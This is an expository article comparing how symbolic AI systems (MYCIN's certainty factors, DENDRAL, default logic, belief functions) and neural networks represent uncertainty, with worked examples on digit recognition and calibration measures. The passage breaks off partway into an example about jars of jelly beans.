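# How symbolic and statistical AI represent uncertainty, and what the difference means for reliability

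## What it means for a machine to be uncertain

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have represented knowledge in two main ways. In symbolic AI, people write statements and rules about named things, and a program applies them. In statistical AI, whose leading form today is the neural network, a program adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Both kinds of program receive inputs that do not determine the answer, such as a blurred photograph or a symptom common to several diseases. They differ in where they represent the resulting uncertainty and in whether people or later steps of the program can use it.

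Symbolic and statistical AI have both long been applied to the small problem of reading handwritten digits. Suppose a scanned character is a near-vertical stroke with a faint mark at the top left, which may be the bar of a 7 or dirt beside a 1.

### A smudge, read by rules and by a network

Each reading of the smudge, such as "this character is a 1", is a proposition, a statement that is true or false. A person writes rules of the form "if E then H" in terms of such propositions. *Handwritten Numerical Recognition Based on Multiple Algorithms* (Kimura and Shridhar, 1991) describes a digit reader that used such rules. The program traced the left and right outlines of a character and checked them against logical expressions written for each digit. One rule for a 5 required abrupt jumps in both outlines. The program ran its rules twice, with different thresholds for what counts as a jump. If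 both passes matched the same digit, it output that digit. If they matched different digits, it output both ("1 or 7"). If only one pass found a match, it output "may be 1", and if neither did, it rejected the character. On 17,394 test characters, the rules got 77.40% right and 0.17% wrong, left 19.21% with more than one reading and rejected 3.22%.

So written rules can express doubt, and these did so for about a fifth of the characters. But "1 or 7" doesn't show which digit is more likely, and the rules can express only the kinds of doubt that somebody wrote a case for. Other designers attach a number to every rule, such as a certainty factor. Writing the rules is also hard. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives the example of the intuition that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the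 bottom right. It warns that anyone who tries to make this precise gets lost in "a morass of exceptions".

A neural network starts from examples instead. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by weights, adds the results and passes on a new signal. Training sets the weights, which are not probabilities. In the textbook's example, a unit decides whether to go to a cheese festival, with a weight of 6 on good weather, 2 on having company and 2 on nearby public transport. The answer is yes if the total exceeds 5, so the weather alone decides it. The 6 measures how much good weather counts, not how likely it is. Another unit in the same chapter has weights of −2, which can't be probabilities because a probability is never negative.

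At the network's output, a function called softmax turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, so they look like probabilities. If the smudge's raw score for "1" is 0.85 higher than its score for "7", and the other eight digits score far lower, the outputs are about 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "7". This answer ranks the two readings, unlike "1 or 7".

### What 0.7 could mean

Such a number is usually interpreted as a degree of belief, which is how strongly a reasoner holds a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) starts from the assumption that every proposition is either true or false. A reasoner is uncertain about a proposition when they do not know which it is, and the probability measures that ignorance.

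A probability is different from a degree of truth, which measures how far a vague statement holds. Logics of degrees of truth compute the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, but probability cannot work that way. Suppose "this is a 1" has probability 0.5, so "this is not a 1" also has probability 0.5. If the probability of "A and B" depended only on the probabilities of A and B, then "this is a 1 and this is a 1" would have the same probability as "this is a 1 and this is not a 1". In fact, the first has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.

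A degree of belief also differs from a belief about chance. Believing that there is a 70% chance of a 1 means accepting a claim about the world, roughly that 70% of marks like this one turn out to be 1s, and one can hold that claim firmly or weakly. Believing to degree 0.7 that this character is a 1 is a partial belief about a single character. Hosni and Landes cite the mathematician Émile Borel's point that it makes sense to be uncertain about a coin that has already landed, as long as nobody has looked. The same is true of the smudge, which has already been written, so no chance process remains.

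Imagine two postal clerks who are both 70% confident that a handwritten mark is a 1. One has sorted thousands of similar marks and is nearly sure that about 70% of them are 1s. The other has seen only ten. They would make the same bet on this mark, but a few surprising cases should change the second clerk's confidence much more than the first's. A single output of 0.7 from a network does not distinguish between these two situations.

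Bayes' rule gives the way evidence should change a degree of belief. For the smudge it reads

$$P(1 \mid \text{image}) = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 1)\,P(1)}{P(\text{image})}$$

$P(1)$ is the prior, the probability of a 1 before anyone sees the image, and $P(\text{image} \mid 1)$ is the probability that someone writing a 1 leaves a mark like this. The left side is the posterior, the probability of a 1 given the image. Suppose 7% of written 1s look like the smudge and 3% of 7s do. If the two digits are equally common and the character must be one of them, the posterior for a 1 is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.03), or 0.7. Now suppose the character comes from a form on which 7s are three times as common as 1s. The posterior drops to 0.0175/(0.0175 + 0.0225), or about 0.44, so the better guess for the same image is now a 7.

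Kimura and Shridhar included a second, statistical program derived from this rule. They assumed that all ten digits were equally common, and had the program reject a character when its two best scores were too close. Because the program expressed its doubt as a number, an operator could choose how much to tolerate by setting the threshold. With a strict threshold, the program's error rate on the test characters was 0.00%, but it rejected 34.16% of them. With a loose one, it rejected 0.37% and got 2.05% wrong.

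### Where a network's doubt sits

Two of the three places to look for doubt in a network are its output and its internal activity, which is the pattern of signals in the layers before the output. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) compared these two in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. They measured doubt in the output by the highest softmax value or the spread across classes. For the activity, they fitted a statistical model to the patterns that training images produce and scored how improbable a new image's pattern is. A network can give a confident output for an image that produces an unusual pattern.

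The last place uncertainty can appear is in disagreement between models that fit the data equally well. Two networks might each assign a probability of 0.5 to "1" and 0.5 to "7". In a second pair, one network might assign all its probability to "1" and the other all its probability to "7". The average is 0.5 for each digit in both cases, and only comparing the individual networks shows whether they are each uncertain or disagree. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the average uncertainty of the individual models plus a term for their disagreement. In this example, the disagreement term is zero for the first pair and equals the total uncertainty for the second.

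Researchers usually read the average part as data uncertainty, which remains however much one learns, and the disagreement as model uncertainty, which more training data would remove. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates data uncertainty with a handwritten digit that even a person looking at the original paper may be unable to identify as a 1 or a 7. Real networks do not separate the two kinds this cleanly. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) trained small digit-recognition networks from six random starting points. Among the examples they inspected, the networks varied most on digits with more than one valid reading, although in theory they should all have been similarly uncertain about those digits.

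These places differ in how much work it takes to use the information they hold. Uncertainty is explicit when a stated proposition has a value attached that the system's later steps or its users can use directly. The 0.7 for "this is a 1" is explicit because a sorting machine could send every character below 0.95 to a clerk. Uncertainty is implicit when the weights, activity or varied outputs contain information about likely error that takes an extra step to extract. Someone has to fit the model of normal activity or train the additional networks (and, with language models, test what the activity encodes) before later steps or users can respond to that information.

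A classifier's output can express uncertainty about which class an input belongs to without showing whether it belongs to any of them. A digit network's ten outputs are probabilities that assume the image shows a digit, and they sum to 1 whatever the image shows. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reported that random noise fed to a digit classifier received a predicted class probability of 91%. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown an airplane, which may share some feature that separates cats from dogs and will then be labeled confidently as one of them. Pearce and colleagues found, however, that output confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, often enough to be a useful warning. It also falls on ordinary ambiguous digits, so a low value doesn't show whether the image is unfamiliar or just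 ambiguous. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) listed recent papers that used the output's spread to detect unfamiliar inputs, none of which had examined this confusion between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs.

Even the question "which digit is this?" can refer to what the writer intended or what readers see. Pavlovic and colleagues had 480 people relabel digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and from a synthetic set of ambiguous digits. Participants answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits, so they could reject all ten, which the usual ten-output network cannot do. About 40% of the MNIST sample drew some disagreement, and for about 3% the majority chose a different digit from the official label. If a writer meant a character as a 7 but most readers see a 1, a forecast of 0.7 for a 1 could be a reasonable prediction of what readers will see but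 a poor one of what the writer intended.

### Checking the numbers against outcomes

If a system gives a 0.7 probability that a character is a 1, nobody can check that probability from the one case, because the character either is a 1 or isn't. But a large set of forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is agreement between confidence and frequency. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. If a system makes 100 claims with 80% confidence and 62 are true, it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

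Expected calibration error, which *V-ECE* (2026) traces to work by Naeini and colleagues in 2015, averages such gaps. The analyst sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The result depends on the bins. Add to the 100 claims above another 100 at 60%, of which 78 are true. With separate bins each group is off by 18 points and the error is 0.18. Put all 200 in one wide bin, and the average confidence is 70%, the accuracy is 70% and the error is zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes a further weakness: where a system is nearly always right, uniformly high confidence earns a deceptively low error.

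The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. For the 100 claims at 80%, the average is 0.268. These overconfident forecasts scored worse than stating 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25. Stating 62% every time would have scored 0.236.

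That last forecaster is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which claims are true. Statisticians therefore split the Brier score into parts, a method that *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) credits to Murphy in 1973. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) gives the score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. For the 100 claims at 80%, these terms are 0.032, 0 and 0.236. Discrimination is zero because every claim got the same probability.

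A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Good calibration can occur with poor discrimination. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested detectors for a rare type of language-model error. Their expected calibration error was below 0.02, which looks excellent, but their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. A detector that always forecast the error's low base rate would have been just as well calibrated, but it couldn't have helped decide which answers to hold back.

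When a system's confidence only weakly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, having it decline doubtful answers also discards many valid ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a well-calibrated system with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, toward the low end of the range its literature review found for factual questions. Cutting the errors to 5% required discarding 52% of the valid answers.

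Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models for the probability that scientific hypotheses were supported. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses usefully, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither model's Brier score was significantly better than that of a forecaster who always gave the base rate, mainly because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A simple rescaling, fitted to past outcomes, can correct such probabilities. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so it cannot help a system that is equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

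## Rules with and without numbers, 1956 to 1984

AI research began in earnest after a summer conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and many of the early programs worked by logic. Such a program starts with a list of sentences and derives new ones from them. It may prove a given sentence, disprove it, or do neither. The program can therefore represent not knowing whether a sentence is true, but it has no way to treat one unproved sentence as more likely than another.

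McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, described how a program of this kind might decide what to do. It would store its knowledge as logical sentences, search for actions that it could prove would reach its goal, and carry them out. But everyday plans can rarely be proved to work. McCarthy and Hayes's example is a plausible rule that if someone looks up a friend's telephone number and dials it while the friend is at home, the two will then be in conversation. The rule can fail if the page is missing from the directory, the caller is blind, somebody has inked out the number, or the telephone company entered it wrongly. It can also fail if the friend got a telephone only recently, the telephone system is out of order, or the friend suddenly falls ill. A programmer can write an exception for each of these cases, but it is easy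 to think of more.

McCarthy and Hayes proposed putting the word "normally" into the rule instead. They added three operators to the logic and linked them like this:

$$\text{normally}(A),\ \text{consistent}(A) \vdash \text{probably}(A)$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the program may derive the sentence on the right from those on the left. If dialing the number normally leads to a conversation, and nothing on the program's list contradicts this for today's call, the program may conclude that the call will probably succeed. If the list also contains "the telephone system is out of order" and a rule that a broken system prevents conversation, the program can't draw that conclusion. The programmer therefore doesn't have to write every possible exception into the rule in advance.

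"Probably" has no degrees in this scheme. Another of the proposed rules lets the program infer a conclusion that is probably true from any number of premises that are probably true. With numerical probabilities, the doubt would accumulate. If ten independent premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten are true is only about 0.35. McCarthy and Hayes expected their program to sometimes derive both "probably A" and "probably not A", which should set off a search for the contradiction. They also noted that no general procedure can establish consistency, so a real program could only check for it partially. They called the scheme very tentative.

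Other researchers had often suggested attaching probabilities to the sentences. McCarthy and Hayes agreed that the logic would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, such as the chance that a call fails, but they had two objections to giving every sentence a probability. First, they saw no clear way to choose a number that matched people's conviction in sentences about "all" or "some" things. "Everyone who dials the right number gets through" is almost certainly false, since one failed call refutes it, yet people rely on something like it every day. Second, they argued that people don't ordinarily have the information needed to assign the numbers, so a system that required numbers couldn't express much of what people know.

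### Why DENDRAL managed without numbers

The second objection became a practical matter at Stanford University, where researchers were building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field. One of the first was DENDRAL, begun around 1965, which worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives figures for one problem, finding every possible arrangement of atoms with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N. Geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Knowledge of how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading the output of a mass spectrograph, which breaks molecules up and measures the fragments, left 1,284,792, and basic chemistry left 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements then left a single candidate.

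DENDRAL's rules were categorical, so their conclusions carried no degree of belief. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in a retrospective book by the builders of a later Stanford program, explains why this was enough. DENDRAL's model of mass spectrometry largely ignored the statistical side of the process and treated each event as either occurring or not. Its designers could also nest the rules so that contradictory evidence never arose.

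That later program was MYCIN, which the Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on meningitis and blood infections. It asked about the patient and the laboratory results, looked for likely causes on a list of 120 organisms, and recommended antibiotics. The doctors who supplied its rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Rules about the same organism could conflict, and the builders never found a way of nesting them that removed the conflicts. So they attached a number to each rule and another to each stored conclusion. MYCIN could then store several candidate organisms for one infection, each with its own level of support.

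The builders first tried to treat these numbers as probabilities and combine them with Bayes' rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, reports that they could not get enough separate numbers from the experts to do this, especially once they included the costs and benefits of each treatment. McCarthy and Hayes were therefore right that the necessary numbers were not available in this field. But the experts were willing to give one rough number per rule, so the builders designed their method around that.

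### How certainty factors combine

The number on each rule was a certainty factor, which runs from −1 to 1 and gives how far the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. In effect, the builders asked the doctors how much more strongly they believed a conclusion $h$ after learning the evidence $e$ than before. For supporting evidence, the answer is roughly

$$\text{CF} \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

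or the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes.

A certainty factor measures how much evidence changes belief in a hypothesis, which is easy to confuse with how probable the hypothesis is. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gave an example with two hypotheses. Evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9, which removes half the doubt and gives a certainty factor of 0.5. The same evidence raises the second from 0.2 to 0.8, for a certainty factor of 0.75. A program that ranks hypotheses by certainty factor will put the second one first, although it is still less probable. MYCIN's builders replied that when many organisms compete, each starts with a low probability, and the certainty factor is then close to the posterior. That is reasonable for identifying an organism, but MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions,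 where the assumption fails because one of the two answers must start at a probability of 0.5 or higher.

Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates the arithmetic with a story about a burglar alarm. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbor Dr. Watson, who says the alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule "if Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing" has a certainty factor of only 0.5. Another neighbor, Mrs. Gibbons, has an occasional drinking problem but is more reliable, so the rule for a call from her has a factor of 0.9. A third rule, "if the alarm is ringing, then there is a burglary", has a factor of 0.99.

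If both neighbors call, two rules support the same conclusion. The program combines their factors $x$ and $y$ in parallel:

$$x + y(1 - x) = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

Watson's call closes half the gap between no support and certainty, and Mrs. Gibbons's call closes nine-tenths of what is left. The order of the calls doesn't affect the result. When two rules both count against a conclusion, the calculation is the same with the signs reversed.

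The next step is serial, because the conclusion about the alarm is the evidence for a burglary. The program multiplies the two factors, 0.95 × 0.99, and gets 0.94. If the calls had counted against the alarm, the burglary rule would have had no effect.

Rules can also have several conditions. Heckerman's example is a rule with a factor of 0.9 that concludes "heart attack" from chest pain and shortness of breath. A grimace supports chest pain at 0.7, and a hand clutching the throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9. For conditions joined by "and", the program takes the minimum, here 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's factor to get 0.63. For conditions joined by "or", it takes the maximum, so if either symptom had been enough, the result would have been 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

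With these operations, two ways of writing the same knowledge can give different answers. MYCIN's builders encouraged rule writers to split a rule of the form "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. Suppose the original rule and the three new ones each have a factor of 0.5, and A, B and C are all certain. The original rule gives D a factor of 0.5, but the three rules combine in parallel to give 0.875. The builders knew about this and doubted that it would matter much in practice.

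MYCIN also treated any condition with support of 0.2 or less as unknown, and didn't go on to ask about the rule's other conditions. The builders added this cutoff to spare users pointless questions, but it also affected the conclusions. Two rules that each support an organism at 0.1 combine to 0.19, which is below the cutoff, but a third such rule raises the total to 0.27. Long chains of reasoning could also fall below the cutoff. Three successive rules at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 give just under 0.2, even if the first condition is certain.

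### Faults the builders found

In parallel combination, each supporting rule moves belief part of the remaining distance to 1, however weak the rule is. Ten rules at 0.1 give 0.65, and 44 give 0.99. Ten rules at 0.3 give 0.97. With enough weak evidence, every hypothesis ends up near 0.99, and the numbers no longer show which hypotheses are well supported and which are barely supported. MYCIN's builders considered damping this effect but never did, because usually only a few rules bore on the same conclusion.

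The builders also had a reason to want some overlap between rules. A high fever and a high white-cell count both indicate a severe infection, so if one measurement is missing or wrong, the other can make up for it. But when both are present and correct, the program may count much the same information twice. They dealt with this by hand, grouping related signs into one rule or lowering the factors.

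Contrary evidence caused a different failure. The original program kept separate totals for and against each hypothesis and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the support for an organism to about 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just under the cutoff, and MYCIN dropped the organism. From about 1977 the group used a new formula by Bill van Melle for factors of opposite sign:

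$$\frac{x + y}{1 - \min(|x|, |y|)}$$

For 0.999 and −0.8 this is 0.199/0.2, or about 0.99, so the organism stays on the list. When the two sides are nearly equal, the result is small. For example, 0.55 and −0.5 give 0.1.

The numbers had no single clear meaning, and no formula could fix that. One rule recommended treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Other organisms also infect burns, but the rule omitted them because missing *Pseudomonas* would be so dangerous. The rule's factor therefore reflected both how likely the organism was and how much harm a mistake would do.

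Factors also combined a rule's strength with its author's doubts about the rule. A factor of 0.2 could mean that the evidence raised the probability of the conclusion by a well-established 20%, or that the author suspected some connection but was only 20% sure of it. Two authors could therefore write down the same number for different reasons, like the two postal clerks who were both 70% confident, one after thousands of marks and the other after ten. An author who was 90% certain that a rule's strength was 0.5 had nowhere to record the 90%.

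This mixing makes it hard to check the numbers against outcomes. Suppose MYCIN gave *Pseudomonas* a factor of 0.8 in 100 patients and 30 of them had it. The rules might overestimate the probability of infection, or their factors might have been set high as a sensible precaution because the infection is deadly. *Major Lessons from This Work* concedes that certainty factors are better understood as measures of how important it is to act on a conclusion than as measures of belief.

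### Did the exact numbers matter?

In February 1976 the group argued by e-mail about how precise the factors should be. Victor Yu, who was developing the meningitis rules, used factors as low as 0.05, in steps of the same size, so that many small clinical signs could add up to a reason for treatment. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody had a clear sense of how 0.05 differed from 0.1, although in that range a small change could decide whether later rules ran. Above 0.2, he said, even large changes made little difference. Yu answered that this was certainly untrue of the meningitis rules. Clancey also doubted that an expert could weigh each sign without knowing the others. A doctor might see six signs that each pointed weakly to a fungus as an odd combination that needed explaining, rather than as good evidence of a fungus. Jan Aikins, another member, worried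 that infectious-disease experts elsewhere would reject Stanford's numbers, and that defining them strictly would only invite disagreement.

Three years later, Clancey and Greg Cooper ran an experiment on ten meningitis cases from an earlier formal evaluation of MYCIN. The program stored certainty factors on a scale of 1,000 steps. Clancey and Cooper rounded the factor on every rule to a coarser scale of ten, five, four, three or two intervals, treating negative factors the same way. With five intervals, the only positive values were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The program combined the rounded factors as usual, without rounding the intermediate results, and cut off the final list of organisms at the largest gap in support. Clancey and Cooper then compared the organisms it identified and the therapy it recommended with the results from the original factors.

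| Intervals | Values a rule could have (0 to 1) | Same organisms and therapy | Different organisms | Different organisms and different therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | steps of 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | steps of 0.2 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | steps of 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0.333, 0.666, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Each row covers ten cases, and those in the last column are also counted in the column before it. With five intervals, the therapy never changed. With three, the list of organisms changed in five cases, but the therapy changed in only one. Even with two intervals, when the list changed in nine cases, the therapy stayed the same in seven.

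The factors assigned to the rules probably explain the collapse at two intervals. Among rules that were not certain, the most common factors were 0.8 and 0.2. A five-interval scale keeps both exactly, and a three-interval scale moves them to about 0.67 and 0.33. A two-interval scale has only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, so 0.8 rounds to 1 and 0.2 rounds to 0. The system then treats strong evidence as proof and ignores much of the weak evidence.

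*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons why the results were otherwise so stable. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and the conditions of its rules were often certain, so errors had little chance to multiply. Often only one rule supported a conclusion, so there was nothing to combine. And one drug often works against many organisms, so a doctor can misidentify some of them and still choose the right treatment. Crude numbers are enough under these conditions, and some systems could do without numbers. SACON, which the group built on MYCIN's framework, performed well with every certainty factor set to 1.

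MYCIN's builders admitted that if it had needed to name the single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was the best. Adams thought that short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses had probably protected MYCIN, and expected the method to do worse in many other fields.

The experiment was small. It compared MYCIN only with itself, so it could show that rounding changed a treatment, but not whether the new treatment was worse. It also did not test for errors common to both scales. If the doctors had overrated every sign of one organism, the coarse and fine scales would have given the same wrong answer. Clancey and Cooper showed that the rules did not need precise numbers, but not that the numbers or the rules were right.

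### Where the rules ran out

MYCIN's designers had also prepared it for all ten cases. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original plans and usually fail to detect their own limitations. But he reported that when physicians used MYCIN as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

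McCarthy's example was a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, for whom MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were over, because the diarrhea needs treatment too. More accurate certainty factors would not have helped, since the user had already entered the organism. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death, so it could represent uncertainty about which bacterium a patient had but not about whether killing it was enough.

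MYCIN had one crude check for unfamiliar inputs. If a user typed the name of a bacterium that wasn't on its list, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it displayed "unrecognized response". The check covered only vocabulary, so the cholera case passed it. Every word was in the program's vocabulary, but the program lacked the knowledge the case required.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat devoted a long research project to overcoming brittleness. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's definition and named the two main limits on large software as the labor of writing it and its failure on problems its builders had not foreseen. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the same period, Lenat joked that MYCIN, if asked to help with a broken bicycle, would diagnose which kind of meningitis the bicycle most likely has.

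Lenat's best-known example is a car with measles. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote in 1987 that a program for diagnosing skin diseases "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles, but they named no program and reported no test. *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Stanford Magazine's 2023 obituary of Lenat, presents the story as a real event in which a 1980s program diagnosed Lenat's own Chevy, and says he loved telling it. Somebody may have tried it, but the 1987 version supports it only as an illustration. The illustration is sound, because a program with rules connecting spots to diseases can apply them to a car if nobody thought to make it ask whether the patient is alive.

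An author can add that question, but other gaps will remain. In the talk, Lenat described a medical rule under which the program concludes that a patient has whatever the patient reports having. The rule works for headaches but fails when a patient lies about insanity in the family, so the author adds an exception, and later another. These exceptions keep coming for the same reason as those to the telephone rule, and few of them concern medicine. Lenat's answer was to write down the missing common sense in the Cyc project, which set out to encode about half a million things that every child knows. The work would take an estimated 250 person-years, and it was meant to let a program fall back on more general knowledge when its specialist rules no longer applied.

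## Why uncertain rules interact, and belief networks, 1985 to the 1990s

While Lenat's group was writing down common sense, other researchers were arguing about how to represent uncertainty in rules numerically. David Heckerman joined Stanford's AI program in the early 1980s after six years in physics, where everyone used probability. In his memoir, *Heckerthoughts* (2023), he recalls being told there that probability was a poor measure of uncertainty and that certainty factors were better.

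The objections to using probability were mostly practical. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN's certainty factors, listed them in the foreword to Heckerman (1991), *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*. Experts could not supply or revise all the probabilities a system needed, and computers could not process them in reasonable time. Thirty yes-or-no propositions have more than a billion combinations, and each combination needs its own probability. Designers could reduce the number by assuming that symptoms are independent of each other once the disease is known, but that assumption was often false.

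### Three camps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted the researchers into three schools in *Uncertainty in AI Systems*, the first chapter of his 1988 book. Logicists wanted to handle uncertainty without numbers. A second group used numbers but invented new rules for combining them. The third group, which included Pearl, wanted to return to probability.

A logicist's program might contain the default rule "birds fly unless proved otherwise". It concludes that a given bird flies, then withdraws the conclusion if the bird turns out to be a penguin. Like McCarthy and Hayes's "normally", which it develops, this approach is attractive because nobody has to invent a number. Fox (1985), in *Strong & Weak Methods*, added that AI often deals with ill-defined problems, which a method with weaker assumptions may suit better than standard probability.

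The best-known of the new calculi was the statistician Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions. *Two Theories of Probability* (1978) gives the example of an elderly neighbor who reports, hesitantly, that Shafer's house was once the office of a small quarry. Suppose this justifies a belief of 0.4 that the story is true. In ordinary probability, the probability that it is false must then be 0.6, although nothing the neighbor said counts against it. In Shafer's theory, the 0.6 can stay uncommitted. Evidence can also support a group of possibilities without being divided among them, as when a laboratory stain narrows an infection to one broad class of bacteria. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), Shafer argued that most applications lack some of the inputs a full Bayesian analysis requires.

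But Shafer's method ignores parts of the evidence that have no stated probabilities. A Bayesian would also ask how likely the neighbor was to tell this story if it were false. Laskey showed in *Belief in Belief Functions* that two situations can therefore produce the same belief function but different Bayesian answers.

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh created fuzzy logic to represent vague terms such as "tall" with degrees of truth. He argued that this vagueness is not statistical, so more measurements of a man's height will not settle whether he counts as tall. In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, Dubois and Prade argued that researchers could use both of these newer theories to represent vagueness and partial ignorance without rejecting probability where it applies.

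Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) called the new theories "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He argued that many of the objections to probability assumed it has to be a frequency in repeated trials, whereas it can measure a reasoner's belief given particular evidence. He would replace the default rule about birds with "most birds fly" and weigh it together with whatever else is known about the bird. A method without numbers can rank the possibilities, but it can't show when even the top one is unlikely. Cheeseman did accept that logic is a reasonable shortcut when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1.

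Cheeseman also answered an argument MYCIN's builders had made for their scheme. An expert agreed that three observations supported *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7, but was uneasy about concluding that they supported "not *Streptococcus*" to degree 0.3. The builders inferred that evidence for and against a hypothesis must be measured separately. Cheeseman pointed out that they had left out the prior. If only 1% of infections are *Streptococcus*, the observations raise its probability from 0.01 to 0.7 and lower the probability of the alternative from 0.99 to 0.3, so they are evidence against the alternative.

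The probabilists also had a theorem, which Heckerman's memoir presents as following from three requirements: a degree of belief is a single number; belief in "x and y" depends only on belief in y and on belief in x given y; and belief in "not x" depends only on belief in x. The physicist Richard Cox proved that degrees of belief meeting these requirements, along with some technical conditions, must follow the rules of probability. Lindley (1987), in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, issued the challenge that anything the alternatives could do, probability could do better.

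The theorem applies only to people who accept its requirements, and Shafer's quarry example violates the third. A belief of 0.4 that the story is true leaves belief in its falsehood anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The dispute is therefore about whether a reasoner needs to record ignorance separately. Cheeseman argued that this depends on the decision. One number is enough for someone who has to bet now, as with the two postal clerks who were both 70% confident, but someone who could wait for more evidence also needs to know how far the estimate might move. Ordinary probability can express that too. In Cheeseman's example, a box prints decimal digits. The probability that the next digit is a 7 is 0.1 at the start and still 0.1 after 10,000 digits, a tenth of them 7s, but the standard deviation of the estimate shrinks from a large value to about 0.003.

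Cheeseman's reply seems right for decisions, but it doesn't supply the missing inputs that worried Shafer. Both sides agreed that a collection of separate rules provides too little structure, and Shafer conceded that this was true even for belief functions.

### Why an uncertain rule cannot stand alone

Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), explained why uncertain rules interact. A rule that is certain, such as "if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect", holds whatever else is known, a property Pearl called locality. It also holds however someone established that the lines are parallel, which Pearl called detachment. An author can therefore add such rules without rereading the others. Expert-system builders attached numbers to their rules to express uncertainty and assumed they could still add rules this way.

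Heckerman and Horvitz's first counterexample uses three opaque jars of jelly beans. Jar 1 has one white bean and one black bean, jar 2 has two white beans, and jar 3 has two black beans. Someone hands you a jar at random, and you draw beans one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. How strongly does a black bean support the hypothesis that you have jar 1?

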